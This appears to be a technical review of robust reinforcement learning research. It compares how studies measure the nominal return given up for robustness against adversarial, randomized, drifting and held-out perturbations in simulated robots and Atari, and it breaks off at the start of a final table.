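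This sweep comes closer than anything else in these studies to a plot of nominal return against perturbation size, but it is unclear whether the adversary was active during scoring. Liu and colleagues say they measured return in the training environment, yet they also define "average performance" as performance with the adversarial perturbation. If the adversary was active, the curve combines the return the policy gave up for robustness with the return a stronger attack takes from any policy. A falling curve would then not establish that robustness requires giving up more nominal return as perturbations grow.

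Their measure of robustness has a similar problem. It divides each policy's return by its return at the original mass, so a lower return at the original mass raises the score. Suppose a standard policy earns 5,000 at the original mass and 3,000 with a heavier body, and a robust policy earns 4,000 and 2,800. The robust policy scores 70% and the standard one 60%, even though the robust policy earns less at both masses.

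The base learner may also explain why Tessler and colleagues mostly saw gains in unperturbed performance while Liu and colleagues saw losses. SAC already rewards random actions, so an adversary's interference should help it less than it helps DDPG. Liu and colleagues' strong setting also used twice the α that Tessler and colleagues chose. No experiment in either paper separates the effect of the base learner from the effect of α.

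### Moving the training range towards the test

In Mankowitz and colleagues' method, the agent acts only in the nominal environment. For each step, the simulator also computes the next state under three values of a physical parameter, such as pole length, and the learner updates its value estimate with the worst of the three. A "soft-robust" variant uses their average instead. They used MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization) as the base learner and ran nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies in MuJoCo.

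The training ranges were narrow compared with the tests. The walker's thigh was 0.225 to 0.25 meters long in training, at most 11% above the nominal value, and 0.35 to 0.4 meters in testing, 56% to 78% above it. The cheetah's torso was 0.4 to 0.5 meters long in training but 0.3 to 0.35 meters in testing, on the other side of the nominal value. The robust agent beat the non-robust one in all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat it in all but the cheetah task, perhaps because averaging over longer torsos doesn't prepare a policy for shorter ones.

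They then treated the training range as a variable on two tasks, changing only the third training value.

- **Pendulum Swingup:** the third value, originally 1.2, became 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0. On test values of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, performance rose as the third training value approached them.
- **Cartpole Balance:** the third value, originally 2.1 meters, became 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. On test lengths of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 meters, the robust agents were near optimal when the third value was close to the test lengths. Performance dropped at 3.5 meters but stayed significantly above the non-robust baseline.

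(The paper disagrees with itself on some details: its table of settings lists the pendulum's parameter as mass in one row and length in another, and the middle training value for the cartpole as 1.9 where the text has 1.4.)

The cartpole result matches the worked example. A policy trained to withstand 3.5 meters is more cautious than it needs to be at 2.3 meters, so the robust agent's advantage over the baseline depends partly on how well the researchers guessed the test range. They chose the training and test values by hand, as was common practice, and argue that practitioners often have the domain knowledge to do so. That is reasonable in deployment, but in a benchmark the same person picks both sets of values, and a good match inflates the method's results.

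The robust agent sees three possible next states for each step, so it might win simply by having more data. To check this, the researchers gave the non-robust agent three times as many episodes on both tasks. Its performance on the test values did not increase and in some cases fell, which they attributed to overfitting to the nominal environment. They also moved the nominal environment to the middle or largest training value, and the non-robust agent did better when that environment was closer to the test values. On the cartpole, all agents then performed comparably. On the pendulum, the middle value was still far from the test values, and the robust agent kept a significant lead. How badly the non-robust agent fails therefore also depends on where the researchers place the nominal environment.

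Nominal return appears only for these two tasks, where the robust agents were "competitive with the non-robust agent". That suggests robust training lowered nominal return only slightly, even for the cartpole, whose training range ran from 0.5 to 2.1 meters. But many different policies may balance the cartpole with a near-perfect score, so it is a poor test of whether robustness reduces nominal return. A running task would be more informative because it involves a tradeoff between speed and stability.

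### Training and testing on the same interval

Tanabe and colleagues scored each policy on the same interval it had trained on. They built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo environments, with one, two or three uncertain parameters and therefore 10, 100 or 1,000 test points. They ran each policy for 30 episodes at every point. Testing on the training interval fits the max-min objective well, but the interval only "mostly included" the default parameter values, so for some tasks the nominal environment apparently lies outside the range. The main results tables report only worst-case and average return, so they don't show the cost of robustness.

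What they do show is how the comparison with domain randomization changes with the range. By mean worst-case return, M2TD3 beat domain randomization in 13 of the 19 tasks. By mean average return, it was ahead in six. Two tasks carry the label "Small", which points to a narrower interval, and they can be set beside the regular versions with one uncertain parameter:

| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomization |
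|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

On the regular Hopper task, M2TD3's average return was more than four times its worst-case return. On the small Hopper task, the two differed by 3%, so no parameter value was much harder for the policy than the rest. A worst-case method has little to protect against in that setting, and domain randomization had a higher worst-case return than M2TD3 on both small tasks.

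An optimal worst-case policy could not have lost that comparison. On Small HalfCheetah, the gap of about 1,500 points is roughly seven times its standard error, so M2TD3 fell at least that far short of the optimum. On Small Hopper, the gap of 540 points is less than two standard errors and could be noise. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing a worst case is generally less stable than optimizing an average. M2TD3 also seems to have fallen short on the regular HalfCheetah task, where it gave up about 2,000 points of average return and gained nothing in the worst case. A reader who saw only these HalfCheetah results might conclude that robustness requires giving up a lot of average return, when much of the loss comes from the learning algorithm.

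Tanabe and colleagues also tested what happens when an adversary has too much freedom. M3DDPG, an older multi-agent method, assumes that the parameters can change to their worst value at every time step, but in the tests they stayed fixed for the whole episode. The researchers compared it with a version of their own method that assumed fixed parameters and used the same base learner, DDPG. The fixed-parameter version had the higher worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with one uncertain parameter, its worst-case return was 2,240 versus −130 for M3DDPG, and its average return was 3,500 versus 1,010. They attribute the difference to M3DDPG's adversary being stronger than the problem required. This matches Iyengar's urn, where the player accepted a worse result to guard against a combination that could not occur, although the two algorithms may also differ in how easily they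 train.

### Letting the size vary during training

If a fixed perturbation size is hard to choose, an algorithm could adjust it, as Liu and colleagues do for action perturbations. Their method keeps a moving average of the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. The perturbation coefficient, which plays the role of α and stays between 0 and 1, rises when the current distance is below that average and falls when it is above. The paper's accompanying text describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close.

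They report that their method, with SAC as the base learner, trained more stably and did better than the baseline when environment parameters such as mass changed. The practical argument for it is that one training run replaces a search over α for every task. But the method still has its own settings, including a learning rate for the coefficient, and comparing it only with a fixed α = 0.2 would overstate its advantage. The fair comparison is with the best fixed α for each task, which in their own sweep was often near zero when judged by return in the training environment.

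Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the damage an attack may do instead of its size. Their example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from a large disturbance, while on the bridge the same disturbance makes crossing impossible. A single radius for the whole environment is therefore too weak in one place or too strong in the other. Their rule lets an attack go only so far that a fraction φ of the gap between nominal and worst-case value stays within reach:

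$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \varphi\,\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each Q is the expected return of the best policy for that environment after taking action a in state s. The paper writes α for φ, but here a larger value means a weaker attack. If the nominal value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20, φ = 0.3 requires that a return of at least 44 remain attainable.

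The fraction φ sets how large a gain in worst-case value justifies a loss in nominal value. Apart from a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain exceeds φ/(1 − φ) times the loss. At φ = 0.3, the agent accepts a nominal loss of 10 for a worst-case gain above 4.3. At φ = 0.8, the gain must exceed 40 for the same loss. The weight λ in Xu and Mannor's tradeoff curve implies the same ratio, so the designer still chooses how much nominal return to give up but states the choice in terms of return.

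Schott and colleagues give a gridworld example in which attacks change the dynamics and the uncertainty set is fairly large. Ordinary robust planning made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but with φ = 0.3 it reached the goal. With a neural network, the method learns to estimate the return under each perturbation size and uses those estimates to choose the size. It can apply to observations as well as dynamics. Schott and colleagues claim that intermediate values of φ preserved nominal performance, gave robustness over a wide range of perturbation sizes, and beat training with a fixed radius or with radii drawn uniformly at random.

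The rule has a drawback when the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward. That attack leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the nominally best policy is also optimal under attack. Robustness then requires no inherent loss of nominal return, but the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a safer route over a risky one with a higher nominal return. It learns to recover from disturbances on the path it would have taken anyway. Reporting only the preserved nominal return would not reveal this.

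### Which costs belong to the method

Most of the costs and gains above reflect a combination of method, perturbation size and base learner. The pendulum failure in Tessler and colleagues, the losses at α = 0.2 in Liu and colleagues, and the near-zero cost in Mankowitz and colleagues, measured on two tasks with hand-picked ranges, are best read as results for those settings. A cost can be attributed more confidently to the method when all methods use the same range and a rival does better on the method's own objective, as domain randomization did on Small HalfCheetah. RARL's negative costs also suggest an effect of the learning process, but it is hard to say how far they generalize because the force limit is unknown.

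*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) makes a related criticism of earlier work, including RARL and action-robust training. It argues that these methods assume someone has already specified and tuned the uncertainty set so that the policy with the best worst case is also the right one to deploy. If the set includes even one environment in which every policy gets the minimum return, all policies have the same worst case and the objective cannot rank them. The intrinsic cost is then zero under the tie-breaking rule used here, but the learner gets no useful signal and may end up with a poor policy. The resulting loss is entirely training shortfall.

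A wide range is the right choice when the policy will face that much variation in use and the task can be solved across the whole range. Tanabe and colleagues give two examples: mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and a single arm whose dynamics drift as it ages. In both, an engineer can measure the variation and set the range to match. Manufacturing tolerances may justify only a narrow range. A delivery robot that carries anything from an empty box to a full load needs a wide one, even though its nominal return will be lower.

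Of the two invented policies in the worked example, B earns 20 points less than A in the nominal environment and 25 more at d = 1. If deployment is either nominal or at d = 1, B has the higher expected return once the perturbed case has a probability above 20/45, or about 44%. If A's failure at d = 1 also causes damage worth 100 points, the threshold drops to 20/145, or about 14%. The better policy therefore depends on how likely the perturbation is for a given user and how much damage a failure would cause.

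## Tests on kinds of perturbation absent from training

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on the same intervals of physical parameters it had trained on. Such a test measures how well a policy fits its training conditions, but the policy may fit them through a general skill or one specific to those conditions. Suppose a four-legged robot trains against pushes only from the left. It can learn to recover its balance quickly, which helps against almost any disturbance, or to lean left all the time, which helps against those pushes but makes a push from the right more dangerous. Both skills raise the score on pushes from the left, so telling them apart requires a test on something absent from training.

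Adding a test on a kind of perturbation absent from training doesn't change the nominal return, so the cost of robustness C stays the same, but it can change the measured protection. Let G be the robust policy's return under a perturbation minus the standard policy's return under the same perturbation. The cost per unit of protection is then C/G. In the worked example, policy B gives up 20 points of nominal return and gains 25 at d = 1, so C/G is 0.8. If B gained only 5 points under some other kind of perturbation, C/G would be 4. If G is zero or negative, the ratio has no meaning, and the user gives up nominal return for a policy that does no better, or does worse, under that perturbation.

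### New sizes, new families and new time patterns

A test perturbation can differ from the training perturbations in three ways:

- Size: the family is the same, but the value lies outside the training range. Mankowitz and colleagues did this when they tested a walker on longer thighs than any in training.
- Family: the kind of change is new, as when Pinto and colleagues trained on forces and tested on mass and friction.
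- Time pattern: the family and the sizes are the same, but the perturbation evolves differently within an episode. A joint sensor that reads 0.1 too high throughout is a different problem from one whose error flips between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step.

The bound that Nilim and El Ghaoui used helps when a test changes only how the perturbation varies over time. A policy's true worst-case return against an adversary free to change the perturbation at every step is a lower bound on its return under every slower pattern of the same size. A policy that copes with constant errors, however, may fail when they flip. For new sizes and new families of perturbation, there is no such bound in either direction.

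### Changes to the screen in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies that play Atari video games from the screen image. The ordinary policies used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The robust policies came from two methods that train against tiny changes to the pixels. SA-DDQN adds a penalty if such a change could make another action look better than the best one. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each action's estimated return under such changes and penalizes overlap between the ranges of different actions.

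The test perturbations were changes of a kind that a camera or a video link might cause: brightness and contrast, compression artifacts, a shift in perspective, blur, a rotation of a few degrees and a shift of one or two pixels. Korkmaz measured the damage as

$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{min}}},$$

where the last term is the lowest possible score in the game. An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means total collapse.

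Korkmaz concluded that the adversarially trained policies were less robust than the ordinary ones, based on an experiment that varied the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy and a negligible impact on the ordinary one. The ordinary policy was also more robust over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artifacts.

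A second experiment tested each change at one fixed size and gave quite different results. It covered two games (BankHeist and Pong), six changes and three training methods, and the impact was at least 0.95 in 32 of the 36 combinations. The four exceptions were all adversarially trained policies. One was SA-DDQN in BankHeist, where blur had an impact of 0.003, compared with 0.983 on the ordinary policy. Korkmaz had taken the sizes from an earlier experiment in which they severely damaged ordinary policies, so most of these tests were too hard to separate the methods. A reader who saw only this experiment might rank SA-DDQN first.

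Brightness changes also partly overlap with the perturbations SA-DDQN is certified against. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports that the certified protection covers changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Raising every pixel by one level is therefore within the certified range. The brightness settings in the later paper imply the same scale, so an increase of 3.1 would be about three times the certified size and an increase of 20 about twenty times. The test therefore changes the size of the perturbation as much as its kind. The comparison is still fair, because the ordinary policy had no protection and withstood the same change.

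The earlier paper also suggests a mechanism. Korkmaz searched for the smallest pixel change that would make a policy switch its action, then split that change into spatial frequencies. Fine detail has high frequency, and broad light and dark areas have low frequency. In all three games studied, the changes that fooled adversarially trained policies had more of their energy at low frequencies. Training had apparently shifted the policies' vulnerability away from fine detail. A uniform change of brightness has the lowest possible frequency, while blur mostly removes fine detail. The mechanism would therefore explain both the collapse under brightness changes and SA-DDQN's resistance to blur in BankHeist. It doesn't explain why blur ruined RADIAL's performance in the same game (an impact of 0.985).

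These experiments are decent evidence that G can be negative outside the trained set, but they don't show how much clean score is lost per unit of protection. The impact measure, like Liu and colleagues' robustness ratio, divides by each policy's own clean score, so it shows neither that loss nor how many points each policy still earned under perturbation.

### Perturbations that drift

Most robust training lets the adversary choose afresh at every time step, within a fixed limit. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that such an adversary can blow the wind hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They argue that preparing for this may make a policy overly conservative. In their version, the perturbation p at each step has to satisfy two limits,

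$$\lVert p_t\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t\rVert \le \bar\epsilon.$$

In most tasks, the second limit is a fifth of the first. The adversary then needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other, while an adversary without the second limit needs one. The second limit has no effect once it reaches twice the first.

Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, keeps one collection of agent policies and another of adversary policies. Each round adds a new agent trained against a mixture of the existing adversaries, then a new adversary trained against a mixture of the existing agents. They tested GRAD on five MuJoCo robots with attacks on observations, actions and dynamics, and report that it was more robust than earlier methods under both drifting and freely changing attacks. A robot trained with WocaR-RL, an earlier robust method, stayed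 stable under the standard attack but tended to fall to one side under the drifting one. Their explanation is that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes.

Every drifting attack also lies within the standard limit, so the free adversary could have used it too. If a policy does worse under the drifting attack, the search for a standard attack missed the worst case. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a smaller search space can make strong attacks easier to find. The result therefore depends on the strength of the earlier attacks as well as on time patterns. The comparison also favors GRAD, whose adversary obeyed both limits during training. GRAD was tested on the same kind of attack it trained on, while the drifting attack was new to methods trained on the standard attack.

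*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) applies the same idea to physical parameters such as friction, which may move only a limited distance per step. This lies between the static and the dynamic version of the robust problem. The paper trains three versions of the agent that differ in what they observe:

- Oracle-TC sees the current state and the current value of the parameter.
- Stacked-TC sees the current state together with the previous state and action.
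- TC sees only the current state.

If friction drifts slowly, Stacked-TC can use information from the robot's last step about the friction under its next one. That advantage should shrink if friction jumps at random in deployment, so a test with only drifting friction could overstate Stacked-TC's protection. Oracle-TC's score is achievable only on a robot that can measure friction as it walks.

The paper also proves that a policy's worst-case return at two moments t steps apart differs by at most L′t, with

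$$L' = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where L_r and L_P limit how far the rewards and the transition probabilities can move in one step. At γ = 0.99 the two terms are 100 L_r and 9,900 L_P. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, and transition probabilities that drift by only 0.0001 per step exhaust that whole range after about 100 steps. The bound is informative only for very slow drift or short periods.

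### Fine-tuning under one condition, testing under another

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) ran the most complete cross-test in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. They first trained policies offline on a fixed set of recorded expert behavior, then fine-tuned each policy for a million steps in a simulator under one of three conditions. In the normal condition, the motors worked perfectly. In the random condition, a motor fault multiplied each torque by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 (0.5 and 1.5 for the four-legged Ant). In the adversarial condition, a search algorithm picked the factors within the same range that hurt the offline policy most. They then tested every fine-tuned policy under all three conditions. Scores are averages over five runs, on a scale where 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert.

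| Robot | Test condition | Offline only | Tuned, normal | Tuned, random | Tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Normal | 111.1 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Random | 62.9 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Normal | 96.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 75.0 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
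| Ant | Normal | 119.9 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Random | 86.6 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Adversarial | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Under both random and adversarial faults, the policy tuned on that kind of fault scored highest on all three robots, though on Ant the margin under random faults was about one point. In the normal condition, however, the policy tuned on that condition did not score highest on any robot.

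Ayabe and colleagues also say that adversarial tuning kept substantial performance under random faults, and they cite Hopper, where it scored 89.3, about 11 points more than normal tuning. On HalfCheetah the gain was 0.4 points, well within the noise, and on Ant adversarial tuning scored about 4 points lower. Only one of the three robots therefore provides evidence for a general kind of robustness. The held-out test is also mild, because random and adversarial faults belong to the same family and range and differ only in how the factors are chosen.

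The table gives enough detail to calculate the cost per unit of protection. The standard policy here is whichever of the first two policies had the higher nominal score, which was the offline policy on Hopper and HalfCheetah and the normally tuned one on Ant.

| Robot | Cost of adversarial tuning | Gain, adversarial test | Cost per unit | Gain, random test | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
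| Hopper | 26.8 | 69.8 | 0.38 | 26.4 | 1.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.9 | 43.2 | 0.16 | −1.2 | no gain |
| Ant | −2.3 | 58.7 | no cost | −3.8 | no gain |

On Hopper, the nominal return given up per point of protection is almost three times as high under random faults as under the faults used in training, even though the policy and its nominal return are the same. On HalfCheetah, a user who expects random faults gives up 6.9 points of nominal return and gains no protection.

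In the first set of tests, the faults stayed fixed throughout each episode. In a further experiment, Ayabe and colleagues added faults that an attacker recalculated at every step to lower the estimated return. They kept the maximum size the same and tuned policies on each type of fault for three million steps.

| Robot | Test faults | Offline only | Tuned on fixed faults | Tuned on step-by-step faults |
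|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fixed | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | Step by step | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Step by step | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | Fixed | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | Step by step | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

In all six rows, policies scored higher when they were tuned on the same type of fault they were tested on. In the last row, Ant tuned on fixed faults scored about 22 points lower against step-by-step faults than the policy that had never seen a fault, though Hopper and HalfCheetah still gained from mismatched tuning. The two types of fault also come from different search algorithms, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to timing. The step-by-step attacker targeted the offline policy rather than the tuned one. An attacker aimed at each finished policy would probably have produced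 lower scores for the tuned policies.

Tuning on a different kind of fault from the one tested can sacrifice less nominal performance for each point of robustness gained. On HalfCheetah, tuning on step-by-step faults lowered the nominal score from 96.6 to 70.1 and raised the score under those faults by 26.5 points, so each point gained took 1.0 point off the nominal score. Tuning on fixed faults lowered the nominal score only to 93.0 and still raised the score under step-by-step faults by 15.9 points, a loss of about 0.23 points per point gained. A user who could accept the smaller gain would do better with the policy tuned on fixed faults.

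### What DROCO's comparison can show

Qiao, Yang and colleagues introduced DROCO in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (December 2025). The method learns from two fixed datasets, a small one from the target robot and a large one from an altered version of it. For the altered robot's data, DROCO predicts several possible next states on the target robot and learns from the one with the lowest value. This is meant to protect the policy against changes after training.

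Qiao and colleagues tested three kinds of perturbation. Kinematic shifts restrict the joints, morphology shifts resize parts of the body, and min-Q, an adversarial perturbation, replaces the next state with the nearby one that has the lowest estimated value. The training data include the first two kinds, but each policy trained on data with only one of them. For the HalfCheetah policy in the main comparison, the alteration was a back-thigh joint restricted to a hundredth of its normal range, so the kinematic test matched the training data and the morphology test was held out.

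The comparison included IGDF and OTDF, two earlier methods for learning from mixed datasets. The paper reports percentage declines, which can be applied to the clean scores to approximate the scores under perturbation.

| Method | Clean score | Easy kinematic | Easy morphology | Strongest min-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 54.4 (−19.3%) | 39.0 (−42.1%) | 41.9 (−37.9%) |
| OTDF | 79.6 | below 39.8 (over −50%) | 29.9 (−62.4%) | 21.0 (−73.6%) |
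| IGDF | 47.6 | below 23.8 (over −50%) | 10.0 (−78.9%) | 7.6 (−84.0%) |

DROCO kept a larger percentage of its clean score in every column, and its scores under perturbation were also higher. The percentages alone would not have shown this, because OTDF's clean score was 12 points higher. Compared with OTDF, DROCO gave up less than 0.84 points of clean score for each point it gained under the kinematic shift, and about 1.3 under the morphology shift. Another baseline, BOSA, had an even higher clean score of 84.3 but was left out of the perturbation tests. HalfCheetah is also an unfavorable case for DROCO's clean score. Summed over all 16 tasks with kinematic training data, DROCO's clean score was 14% higher than that of the next best method.

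Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's larger decline under the morphology shift to training data that contained no such shifts. That is plausible, but an "easy" morphology shift may just be harder than an "easy" kinematic one. To find out, they could train the same robot on morphology data and check whether the kinematic shift then causes the larger decline.

The baselines' declines show that methods without protection against later changes are fragile in these tests. Because IGDF and OTDF aren't designed for robustness after training, the comparison can't show that DROCO protects better than other robust methods would. A large part of a baseline's decline can also come from the small dataset. On Hopper, IGDF lost 66.9% of its score under an easy morphology shift when it had a tenth of the real robot's data, and 21.8% when it had all of it. The min-Q test particularly suits DROCO, which already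 trains on the least valuable of several predicted next states.

### Protection inside the stated set

Defenders of robust methods reply that a robust method is meant to give the best worst-case return within a stated uncertainty set, so failure outside that set is not a defect. A tester who may pick any perturbation can always find one that breaks the policy. Korkmaz's fixed-size tests broke nearly every policy, which shows how uninformative such tests can be.

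The reply is correct about the theorems. DROCO's guarantee, for example, covers only changes in dynamics up to a certain distance from the training dynamics, so a larger change can't refute it. But the papers usually promise more than their theorems do. Qiao and colleagues motivate DROCO with a robot whose parts wear out after deployment, and wear can change the dynamics by more than the chosen distance. Ayabe and colleagues call their approach "a practical solution for deploying RL policies in real-world robotic systems", but they list delayed actions and motors that reach their maximum torque among the cases it doesn't cover. According to Korkmaz's 2021 paper, the SA-DDQN paper claimed robustness to natural noise in the agent's perception as well as to adversarial changes. A brightness test is a fair test of that claim, even though the certificate doesn't cover it.

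The reply also justifies only a lack of protection, not a robust policy that does worse than the standard one, as happened with brightness in Atari and with step-by-step faults on Ant. Deploying such a policy introduces a new weakness that the cost of robustness doesn't include.

How much this matters depends on which perturbations the policy will meet in use. In the worked example, if every perturbation is of the trained kind and B scores 25 points higher than A under it, B is the better choice once the probability of a perturbation exceeds 44%. If half of the perturbations belong to another family, and B scores only 5 points higher than A on those, the threshold rises to 57%. It rises to 80% if B scores 15 points lower than A on them, and if B scores 25 or more points lower, B is never the better choice.

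## Tests against stronger adversaries of the trained kind

A policy can look more robust than it is even against the kind of perturbation it trained on, because testers can measure its worst performance only if they find the worst perturbation. When two or three physical parameters vary, they can test a grid of values covering the whole range, as Zouitine and colleagues did. There are too many possible errors in the policy's observations for a grid. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and if an error can push each one to the top or bottom of its allowed range, there are 2,048 combinations to choose from at every time step. Testers therefore use an adversary that searches for damaging errors.

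Write J(π, ν) for the return of policy π against adversary ν, and W(π) for the lowest such return over all adversaries that respect the limit on perturbation size. Then for every adversary that a study tries,

$$J(\pi, \nu) \ \ge\ W(\pi).$$

Each test gives an upper bound on the worst-case return W, and the lowest score gives the tightest bound, apart from sampling noise. A weak search for adversaries leaves the bound far above W, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

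The effect on the tradeoff is harder to predict. As with held-out perturbations, the choice of test affects the protection G but not the cost of robustness C. G is the robust policy's worst-case return minus the standard policy's, and a weak search overestimates both returns. If the overestimate is larger for the robust policy, G comes out too large and the tradeoff looks better than it is. If it is larger for the standard policy, G comes out too small and the tradeoff looks worse than it is.

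### Better searches for observation errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the problem that most later work uses, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary changes only what the agent sees. For example, it may add a limited error to a car's GPS reading without changing the car's true position. The radius ε sets the largest error allowed in each observed number.

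Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a training penalty that grows with the largest change in the policy's choice of action that an error within the radius can cause, so the policy learns to act similarly on similar observations. Applied to PPO, this gives SA-PPO, and the SA-DQN policies in Korkmaz's Atari tests came from the same idea. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies against several adversaries, two of them new, and reported much better robustness. They also found noticeably higher returns without any adversary in a number of environments, so the measured cost of robustness there was negative.

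A year later, much of the same team built a stronger test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the fact that once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the agent's reward negated. In a small problem, a solver can find the best adversary exactly and so compute W. For a simulated robot, the researchers train a neural network as the adversary, and they put "optimal" in quotation marks because such a network may fall short. The adversary can thus have a training shortfall of its own, which makes the policy under test look more robust than it is.

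On Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier test had cut the agent's reward to less than a tenth of its normal value, but the learned adversary made the robots run backwards, which gave them a large negative reward. It also lowered the scores of SA-PPO policies more than earlier tests had.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating two weaknesses. A neural network may react too sharply to small changes in its input, which the penalty addresses, but the policy itself may also be fragile. Their gridworld example uses no neural network, and the agent reaches its goal easily when it sees its true position. When an adversary can report a neighboring square instead, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap. A smoother network wouldn't help, because the agent needs a different route or a memory of where it has been. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains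 the agent and the adversary in turn, which takes about twice as many steps.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, a more efficient learned adversary, and PA-ATLA, which trains agents against it. Between ATLA and PA-ATLA agents, each type did better than the other against the adversary it had trained with, but PA-ATLA's lead was much larger. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, which trains no adversary. It estimates the policy's worst-case value directly and trains the policy to raise both this and the ordinary value.

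### Walker2d under a weak and a strong test

Liang and colleagues scored all these methods, and the PPO version of RADIAL, at the same radii. The table shows their results for Walker2d, a two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions, with errors of up to 0.05. Random noise is the weakest of their five tests, and PA-AD gave the lowest score for every policy in the table. The last three columns, calculated from the others, compare each robust policy with plain PPO.

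| Policy | Nominal | Random noise | PA-AD | Cost of robustness | Gain, random noise | Gain, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 | | | |
| SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,465 | 1,042 | −15 | 1,458 | 238 |
| ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 1,224 | 630 | 920 | 420 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,129 | 2,248 | 294 | 1,122 | 1,444 |
| RADIAL | 5,251 | 5,184 | 1,395 | −779 | 2,177 | 591 |
| WocaR | 4,156 | 4,244 | 2,722 | 316 | 1,237 | 1,918 |

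Under random noise, SA-PPO looks almost perfectly robust, losing only 0.5% of its nominal return. Under PA-AD it loses 77%, nearly as much as plain PPO, which loses 82%. Random noise therefore overstates SA-PPO's advantage over PPO, which shrinks from 1,458 points to 238 under PA-AD. It understates WocaR's advantage over PPO, which grows from 1,237 points to 1,918.

ATLA gives up 0.68 points of nominal return per point of protection when protection is measured under random noise, and 1.5 when it is measured under PA-AD. For WocaR, the figure falls from 0.26 to 0.16. The ranking of RADIAL and WocaR also reverses. RADIAL scores 1,095 points more than WocaR in the nominal environment and 940 more under random noise, but WocaR scores 1,327 more under PA-AD. A study that reported only the first two results would give no reason to choose WocaR.

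Some caution is warranted because each row describes one policy, of medium performance among 30, and the drops in nominal return of about 300 points are small beside the episode-to-episode variation in PPO's return (a standard deviation of 635). The changes under PA-AD are much larger than this variation.

The strongest known adversary isn't the strongest against every policy. On Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD, which it had met in training, but 1,529 under SA-RL, the learned adversary from the ATLA work. PA-AD was considered the hardest test available at the time, but a study that used only PA-AD would have overestimated PA-ATLA's worst-case score by about 1,000 points. Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries of each learned type and reported the worst result, which tightens each bound but takes considerable computation.

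### What a wider set of tests found in 2025

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, ran eight tests on every policy at the same radii and reported the lowest score. They trained the learned adversaries with both PPO and SAC, because an adversary's strength also depends on its learning algorithm. Their method, VALT, builds on SAC and derives the adversary from the agent's value estimate, so the adversary needs no extra experience in the environment.

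Their results for WocaR differ a great deal from the original ones.

| Task | Lowest score in the 2022 paper | Lowest score in the 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
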